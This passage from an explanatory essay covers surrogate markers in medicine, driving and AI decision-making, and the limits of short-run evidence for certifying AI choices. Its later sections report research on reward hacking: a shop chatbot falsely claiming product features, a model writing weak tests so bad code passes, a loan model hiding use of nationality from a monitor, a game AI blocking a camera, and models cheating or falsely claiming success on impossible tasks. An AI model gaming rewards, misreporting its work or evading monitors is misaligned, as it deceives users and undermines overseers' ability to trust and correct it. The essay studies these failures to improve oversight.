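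The third measure was what the models wrote. We can judge investors early by grading their reasons before the results arrive, and the AI buyers' notes would often have earned good marks. Customers could react to short deliveries in 323 quarters. The models correctly linked falling orders to their own shortfalls in 69 of these (21%), but they protected all their customers within three days of writing this down in only 12 (4%). In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount.

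To check whether the buyers had good reasons for holding back, the researchers took 50 cases in which two of the models had written that they needed more stock, and replayed the quarters with those orders placed. Profit rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, so the models would have done better to act on their notes. An auditor who reads an AI's reasoning should therefore also check whether its actions follow from that reasoning.

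The researchers also trained a model on complete results. They restored a saved morning between day 60 and day 85, let the model continue four times, and rewarded the attempts that finished with more profit than the original run. On a business it had never seen, the trained model withdrew protection from customers about once a quarter, down from nearly six times before training. Profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be chance. To keep its promise to customers, the model had to buy emergency supplies at about two and a half times the normal price. It spent $11,868 a quarter on them, against $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, which used up much of the gain from its steadier behaviour.

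All of these results come from one simulated trade. The researchers also kept only 18 of 42 candidate tasks, and dropped those in which delayed effects did too little damage. The results are good evidence that models handle large delayed consequences badly, but they don't show how often such consequences occur in real businesses.

### From detection to interval cancers

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or in the usual way, by two radiologists. For the half in the AI group, an AI system scored the images, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read them. The system also marked suspicious areas.

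The first marker was the number of cancers that screening found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that the interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.052). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the figures for all the women as 6.4 and 5.0, or about 29% more cancers found with AI. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

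Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and which are diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

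The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The confidence interval only just meets that test and doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because it includes increases of up to 18%. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), though chance could explain each difference.

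The early marker correctly indicated the direction of the effect but exaggerated its size. In groups of about 53,000, AI support found roughly 74 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards, or about 33 fewer at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Radiologists might have found them at the next screening, or the women might never have noticed them. The expert panel believes radiologists would have found them later, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But slow-growing tumours that would never have done harm are also likely to be small and not to have spread, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter.

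The trial's other headline figure, sensitivity, has the same problem. Sensitivity is the number of cancers caught by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Finding harmless tumours raises sensitivity, even if interval cancers don't fall. If AI had left the interval cancer rate at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to $6.4/(6.4+1.76)$, or 78%.

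The effect on deaths from breast cancer, the final outcome, is still unknown, and this trial is too small to show it. By the formula used earlier for alectinib, detecting a 10% fall in the death rate takes about 2,800 deaths, but the two groups together had only about 780 cancers, including interval cancers. Prentice also used breast screening as an example, and the difficulty he described remains, because nobody has found an intermediate count that captures screening's full effect on deaths.

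Still, the decision to use AI doesn't depend only on deaths. If the AI saves radiologists nearly half their reading and harms nobody, it is worth using in a country with too few radiologists. Showing that it does no harm is less demanding than showing a benefit, and data on interval cancers provide much of the evidence needed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using the system.

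### Automated driving

With automated cars, the final outcome is so rare that nobody can wait for it. Suppose human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. Write $r$ for this rate per mile. If an automated car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death would be $e^{-rn}$. A company can claim with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe once that chance falls to 5%:

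$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

RAND, an American research organisation, made the figure of 275 million miles well known, which assumes that no one dies along the way. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If they cause 20% fewer deaths, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs more than 10 billion miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in just under four years and 10 billion in well over a century.

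Less serious crashes are the obvious marker for traffic deaths. If crashes that injure someone were 100 times as common as deaths, the same fleet could detect a 20% reduction in them in under two years. But the link between injuries and deaths is estimated from human drivers, whose fatal crashes often involve alcohol or speeding. An automated car might avoid most ordinary collisions but occasionally fail badly in a situation it has never encountered, such as a person lying in the road. Injuries would then fall by a larger percentage than deaths, violating the surrogate index's comparability assumption.

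The comparison with human drivers can also go wrong in simpler ways. A fleet that drives only in cities with good weather should be compared with human drivers in those cities, not with a national average. People don't report many of their minor crashes, so they look safer than they are next to a company that reports all of its own. And unlike a drug, which stays the same throughout a trial, the car's software changes, so miles driven by last year's version are evidence about this year's only if the update didn't make the car worse.

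### Training on the marker

Most of these failures have counterparts in medicine and social policy. The onion orders, like torcetrapib, did harm that the marker didn't measure. Early game scores, like the first earnings of people on a training course, don't reflect investments whose benefits come later. Injury rates might fail for automated cars, just as a line fitted to one class of drugs can fail for another.

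A trial can pick out a drug that moves a marker without helping patients, but the drug doesn't change in response to the marker. A chatbot does, because training keeps adjusting it to raise its marker, such as a customer's rating. A shop's chatbot can earn a higher rating by finding a television that really has 8K resolution or by falsely claiming that one does. The false claim can raise the rating even if the shop stocks no such television, because the customer may not find out until they get home. More training can therefore make the rating worse at predicting the customer's outcome. In a simulated shop, Liang and colleagues saw ratings rise during training while customers' results got steadily worse.

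A company that trains a model on a measure can raise that measure directly, so the closest earlier cases are the teacher who rehearses the test and the fund manager who values his own companies. An auditor should therefore ask which measures the company used in training and judge the model on one it did not use. Even that measure becomes less reliable if the company uses it to choose between versions. If the company tries 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, so a fair estimate requires a fresh test of the chosen version.

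## What short-run evidence could certify about long-horizon AI decisions

Suppose a public research funder receives 1,000 applications a year, funds 100, and is considering letting an AI choose which ones. It wants research whose results people still use ten years later, such as a drug or a method that other laboratories have adopted. Two years after the AI's first choices, the funder will have only early papers, citations and reviewers' opinions to judge them by. A government that uses an AI to plan railways and flood defences faces the same delay, although some of its early measures are much better guides to the eventual outcome.

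### The requirements applied to grants and infrastructure

Most grants affect the final outcome through papers, because other people have to hear of a result before they can use it. But a grant can also do good in ways that a count of papers doesn't capture, such as training a student who makes a discovery years later. The main loss from a bad choice is the better project that went unfunded, and nothing measured on the funded projects will reveal it. Flood defences are easier to judge early, because the height of a barrier and the strength of its concrete affect whether houses stay dry, and engineers know fairly exactly how. First-year passenger numbers are a weaker marker for a new railway, since people take years to move near a station.

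The funder probably has thousands of old grants with both their early papers and their ten-year results, which is enough to build a surrogate index. But those records only allow comparisons between projects. To learn what happens when a funder changes how it chooses projects, an analyst would need many past changes of method, each with a comparison group and ten years of follow-up, and hardly any funder will have these.

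A cheaper test is to let the AI choose among the applications of 2016 and see how its choices turned out. Suppose the panel funded 100 projects, and the AI picks 50 of those and 50 that the panel rejected. The 50 shared choices can't show a difference between the AI and the panel. Most of the 50 rejected projects never happened, so nobody knows how they would have done. That leaves the 50 projects that the panel funded and the AI would have turned down. If those include the panel's greatest successes, the funder has a good reason not to use the AI. If they all failed, the funder still doesn't know whether the AI would have done better, because its alternatives might have failed too.

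An AI trained on text from 2026 may also have read which of the 2016 projects succeeded. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing AIs on research problems whose solutions appeared after their training cutoff. This only partly helps with ten-year outcomes, because the training data may still include nine years of papers and citations about the same projects.

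Comparability is the requirement most likely to fail. Researchers wrote the old applications for human reviewers, and they will write differently for an AI. If they also use AI to write papers, a paper takes less work and becomes weaker evidence of a good project. The AI will change too. If its developer replaces it every six months, the funder will be using the twentieth replacement when the first ten-year results arrive. Those results would come from a model no longer in use, whereas a confirmatory drug trial tests the same molecule that patients are taking.

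The funder can easily arrange a later check by letting the AI choose from a random half of the applications and the panel from the other half, and naming in advance the outcome it will measure in ten years, as a regulator does with a provisional approval. The result will come too late to certify the current model, but it can help test the funder's method for admitting models. If every new version has to pass the same tests before it replaces the old one, the funder will eventually learn whether versions that did better on the tests also made better choices. This is a trial-level association, with versions in place of drugs. At two versions a year, collecting 20 data points takes 20 years, ten to release the versions and ten more for the last outcomes to arrive. Even that may be too short for a flood barrier, because a storm big enough to test it may come once in a century.

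### How long a clean record has to be

The funder might instead count serious failures, such as grants to a laboratory that fabricates its results. If each decision has a chance $p$ of failing and the decisions are independent, the chance of $n$ decisions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

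Thirty decisions without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 such decisions, and below 0.1% takes 3,000. The calculation for automated cars applied the same rule to miles instead of decisions.

Decisions by one AI aren't independent, because a flaw in the model affects all of them. Suppose the 300 decisions came from 10 versions that made 30 each, and the outcomes of any two decisions by the same version have a correlation of 0.2. With $m$ decisions per version and a correlation of $\rho$, a standard approximation gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative:

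$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{300}{1+29 \times 0.2} \approx 44$$

The bound is then 3/44, or about 7%.

For example, about a quarter of versions might be bad, with bad versions failing on about a quarter of their decisions and good versions never failing. The correlation within a version is then about 0.2, and the overall failure rate is 6.5%. Ten versions would all be good about 5% of the time, so the funder could see 300 decisions without a failure and still get a bad eleventh version. Other patterns with the same correlation give a smaller upper bound on the failure rate, about 3% in one common model, so 7% is a cautious figure.

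More decisions by the same versions barely help. Even a million decisions by 10 versions provide no more evidence than 50 independent ones. With 30 decisions per version, bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 68 versions, or 34 years at two versions a year. Versions trained on much the same data may also share flaws. If the correlation of 0.2 held across all 300 decisions, and not just within each version, they would be equivalent to about 5 independent decisions, and the clean record would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

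Most disappointing grants lead to little, which doesn't count as failure in this sense. To show that the AI is better than the panel, the funder must compare success rates. Suppose 10% of the panel's grants produce something still in use after ten years, and the AI's true rate is 12%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 3,800 grants in each half, which would take this funder 76 years.

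### Supervising the reasoning instead of the result

Because outcomes arrive so late, some researchers propose judging AI decisions by how the AI reaches them. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this in 2022 on behalf of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. They would split a long task into short steps that people understand, and give the AI feedback on each step. They compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they hadn't seen a similar telescope succeed.

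Judging a decision by checking its steps works well for a flood barrier, because engineers have tested the steps of such a design many times. It works much less well for grants. Reviewers can check an applicant's method and track record, but only the results can show whether a series of sensible checks leads to a good choice.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step for everything that follows, so an AI can learn a series of steps whose payoff comes much later. The new method rewards each step with

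$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves later prospects, made without seeing what the step led to. Training then gives the AI no reason to learn a long plan whose value the overseer can't see in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with the new method earned less measured reward and wrote better code.

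In another experiment, closer to the funder's problem, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model and the one trained with approval both avoided the penalty. But the ordinarily trained model described applicants of some nationalities more negatively, and its later decisions depended on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions changed, but those of the model trained with approval did not. An AI that chooses grants could hide a preference for famous universities in the same way, and a funder that read only its reasons might never notice.

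The benefit disappeared when the approval depended on results. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed model finish each loan decision and used its success as the approval, the hidden use of nationality returned. This is compatible with the simulated shop result, where a chatbot did better when raters learned how a purchase had turned out. The approval method can't prevent flattery because flattering a customer takes a single step, whereas the loan model cheated by using one step to set up the next.

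How well the method works depends on the quality of the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a simple game from the original research, in which an AI should push one box into a hole but can block the camera that watches it and score twice. In the original researchers' published data, the cheating rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and zero with approval. The researchers had calculated perfect approval from the right way to play, and the AI trained with it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced it with approval from a model that had learned to recognise good play. The best AI still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. His training runs were very short, at most 3,072 steps against about a million in the original, so longer training might raise that figure, but a funder would still have no perfect approval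 to start from.

For grants, the overseer would be a panel of reviewers who judge the AI's case for each project. Their approval is only a marker, so the funder still has to find out whether the choices they approve turn out better after ten years. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that rewarding intermediate steps in training is safe exactly when every action that earns the most total step reward is also among the best for the final outcome. If reviewers give a low-risk project 8 points and a riskier but better one 7, an AI trained on their scores will learn to pick the low-risk one. Nobody can check this condition for real grants without knowing the final outcomes.

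Supervising the reasoning can also keep an AI from learning good decisions that its supervisors don't understand. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the AI AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say their method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems. This could matter a lot to a research funder, since some of the best projects look like mistakes to reviewers. There is also commercial and political pressure to focus on measurable results. A reader of the post by Ought objected that the people who run such a system will want to tune all of it to a measurable result. A minister who asks how many papers the grants produced would create the same pressure.

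### Training where feedback is quick

Another proposal is to train AIs on decisions whose results come within days or months, and rely on them to handle longer-term decisions the same way. Optimists expect an AI trained on a very wide range of instructions to learn to do what people ask, whatever the time scale. This may work best for forecasting, because predicting a project's citations one year ahead is similar to predicting them ten years ahead. Historical records could also supply thousands of plans with known one-year results.

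Doubters reply that a longer version of a task is often a different task. Reducing the number of crimes reported in the next ten minutes has little to do with reducing it over ten years. Also, one AI may have learned to make good choices and another to make choices that look good when someone checks. The two could behave identically on every short task and quite differently on a ten-year one, so testing them on more short tasks wouldn't reveal the difference.

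A funder can test part of this over progressively longer periods. It trains the AI to predict which projects will do well after six months, then tests the predictions against two-year results, and later against five-year results. A failure at any stage is useful immediately. Success is evidence too, but it leaves the step from five years to ten untested, and long-run effects don't always follow the earlier trend, as the Tennessee kindergarten classes showed. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that nobody can measure how well training on an easier task carries over to the real one without being able to evaluate performance on the real one.

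### Whether reviewers would catch the errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that people will notice the errors in AI work that is hard to check. They write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and worry that AIs could help produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a new model is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

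They give several reasons. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AIs also make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. And AIs with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. If ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe but all rely on the same wrong assumption, together they are little better evidence than a single paper. The same effect reduced 300 decisions to 44.

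Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues argue that they will become harder to catch as the work becomes harder to check, but they have no measurements comparing how often reviewers miss AI errors and human errors.

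The argument is strongest where an error can't be undone. Bowkis and colleagues note that repeated testing corrects mistakes in fields such as physics, but that a developer who wrongly judges a dangerous model safe may not get a second try. A funder is in a better position, because a year of bad grants wastes money but the funder can choose differently the next year. However, it may not learn of the mistake for ten years, and could repeat it every year until then.

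Reviewers' ability to catch errors can at least be measured early. The paper suggests having an AI hide errors in a set of research papers for another team to find, or asking people from outside a field to supervise work that experts can then grade. A funder could plant 100 flaws in the AI's reports on applications, such as a misread result or an impossible budget. If reviewers miss 40 of them, their approval is a weak marker. Even reviewers who catch all 100 may still miss the kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

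### Deferring to AIs that seem trustworthy

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post, the AI safety group Redwood Research expects that people will have to leave more and more decisions to AIs because checking everything will become too slow and costly. People could defer on some tasks and keep others. The group calls for AIs with good judgement in areas where feedback is poor or missing. It would start with AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, because less capable ones are easier to oversee. The first AIs needn't be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors more trustworthy.

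If that worked, it would also solve the funder's replacement problem, since each version would vouch for the next. But if each handover has a 99% chance of preserving trustworthiness, the chance that all 20 do is 82%, and at 95% per handover it is 36%. Later handovers are safer than these figures imply if each version is better than the last at vetting its successor, but Redwood Research says it is unclear how the process would work or how easy it is to start. The post also mostly sets aside AIs that scheme against their users or behave differently when they are being tested. If an AI might do either, a good test record is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness.

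*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises a concern of Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out." People who want an AI's help because they can't do a task themselves may teach it only their own bad ideas. An AI trained on the panel's past choices would probably copy the panel's prejudices, and the panel's approval would not reveal them.

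### When the AI can aim at the marker

An AI that knows the funder counts papers after two years can choose projects that will produce many quick papers. The past link between papers and later use came from projects chosen by reviewers who weren't trying to raise the count, so it may no longer hold. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a similar example, in which a university department rewards publications and ends up filling journals with variations of the same paper. In Neth's model, resources are limited, and maximising a measure eventually drives everything the measure leaves out as low as it can go. Whether that does harm depends on the starting point. In one example, value is the sum of a measured good and an unmeasured one, and maximising the measured good ends with about 4.25 of it and none of the other. That is a loss for someone who starts with 3 of each and a slight gain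 for someone who starts with 2 of each. A funder that chooses badly today might therefore gain from an AI that maximises the number of papers, and a funder that chooses well would lose. Training the AI against tricks that people discover later is only a partial remedy, because it may learn to avoid only those tricks.

### Rejecting an AI more easily than certifying one

Early evidence can sometimes rule out a bad decision-maker long before it could certify a good one. Showing that the rate of serious failures is below 1% takes 300 independent decisions with no serious failures. But if the rate were 1%, the chance of two or more in the first 30 decisions would be less than 4%, so seeing two that early suggests the rate is higher. Correlation weakens this evidence too, since both failures may come from a single flaw in one version, but that flaw is still a good reason to stop using the version.

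This works because a fabricated result is a bad sign whatever happens later, while a decision that scores low on an ordinary marker may still turn out well. Interferon-gamma, YouTube's demotion of poor videos and most private equity funds would all have looked worse on their early markers than they turned out to be. A funder that dropped an AI because the projects it chose had produced few papers after two years might be rejecting one that backs slow, important work.

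An early result should therefore disqualify an AI only if a good decision-maker would almost never produce it. Some tests for such results take an afternoon. The funder can change the university on an application, as the loan researchers changed the nationality, and see whether the AI changes its decision. The funder can also check whether the papers the AI cites exist and whether the AI's choices follow from its stated reasons. Because these tests can be repeated on every new version, replacing models matters much less here than it does for a ten-year result.

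How much easier it is to reject an AI than to certify it depends on the decision:

| Decision | Early result that should disqualify the AI | What a good early record is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling road repairs | More potholes after a year than on similar roads with the old schedule | A lot, because the final outcome comes quickly and often |
| Designing a flood barrier | The design fails a standard load calculation | A fair amount, although the storm forecast may be wrong |
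| Choosing a railway route | The plan relies on passenger figures that the AI made up | Some, although towns take years to grow around stations |
| Choosing research grants | The choice changes when only the applicant's university changes | Little until the ten-year results arrive |
| Judging whether the next AI is safe to use | The AI misreports a test result | Very little, because a single mistake could be disastrous and hard to detect |

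For road repairs, the claim hardly matters, since a year of results can certify an AI about as well as reject it. It matters much more for grants and for judging the next AI, where the funder or developer can reject many bad candidates within days but may wait years for good evidence about the rest.

Passing these tests raises confidence in an AI, and how much depends on the share of bad AIs the tests catch. Suppose 30% of candidate AIs are bad and the tests never reject a good one. If the tests catch 80% of the bad ones, the share of bad AIs among those that pass is $0.06/0.76$, or about 8%. If they catch only 30%, it is about 23%. A funder can estimate the catch rate by running the tests on models in which researchers have deliberately planted faults, as in the loan experiment. The estimate will probably be too high, because planted faults are usually ones that people know how to look for.
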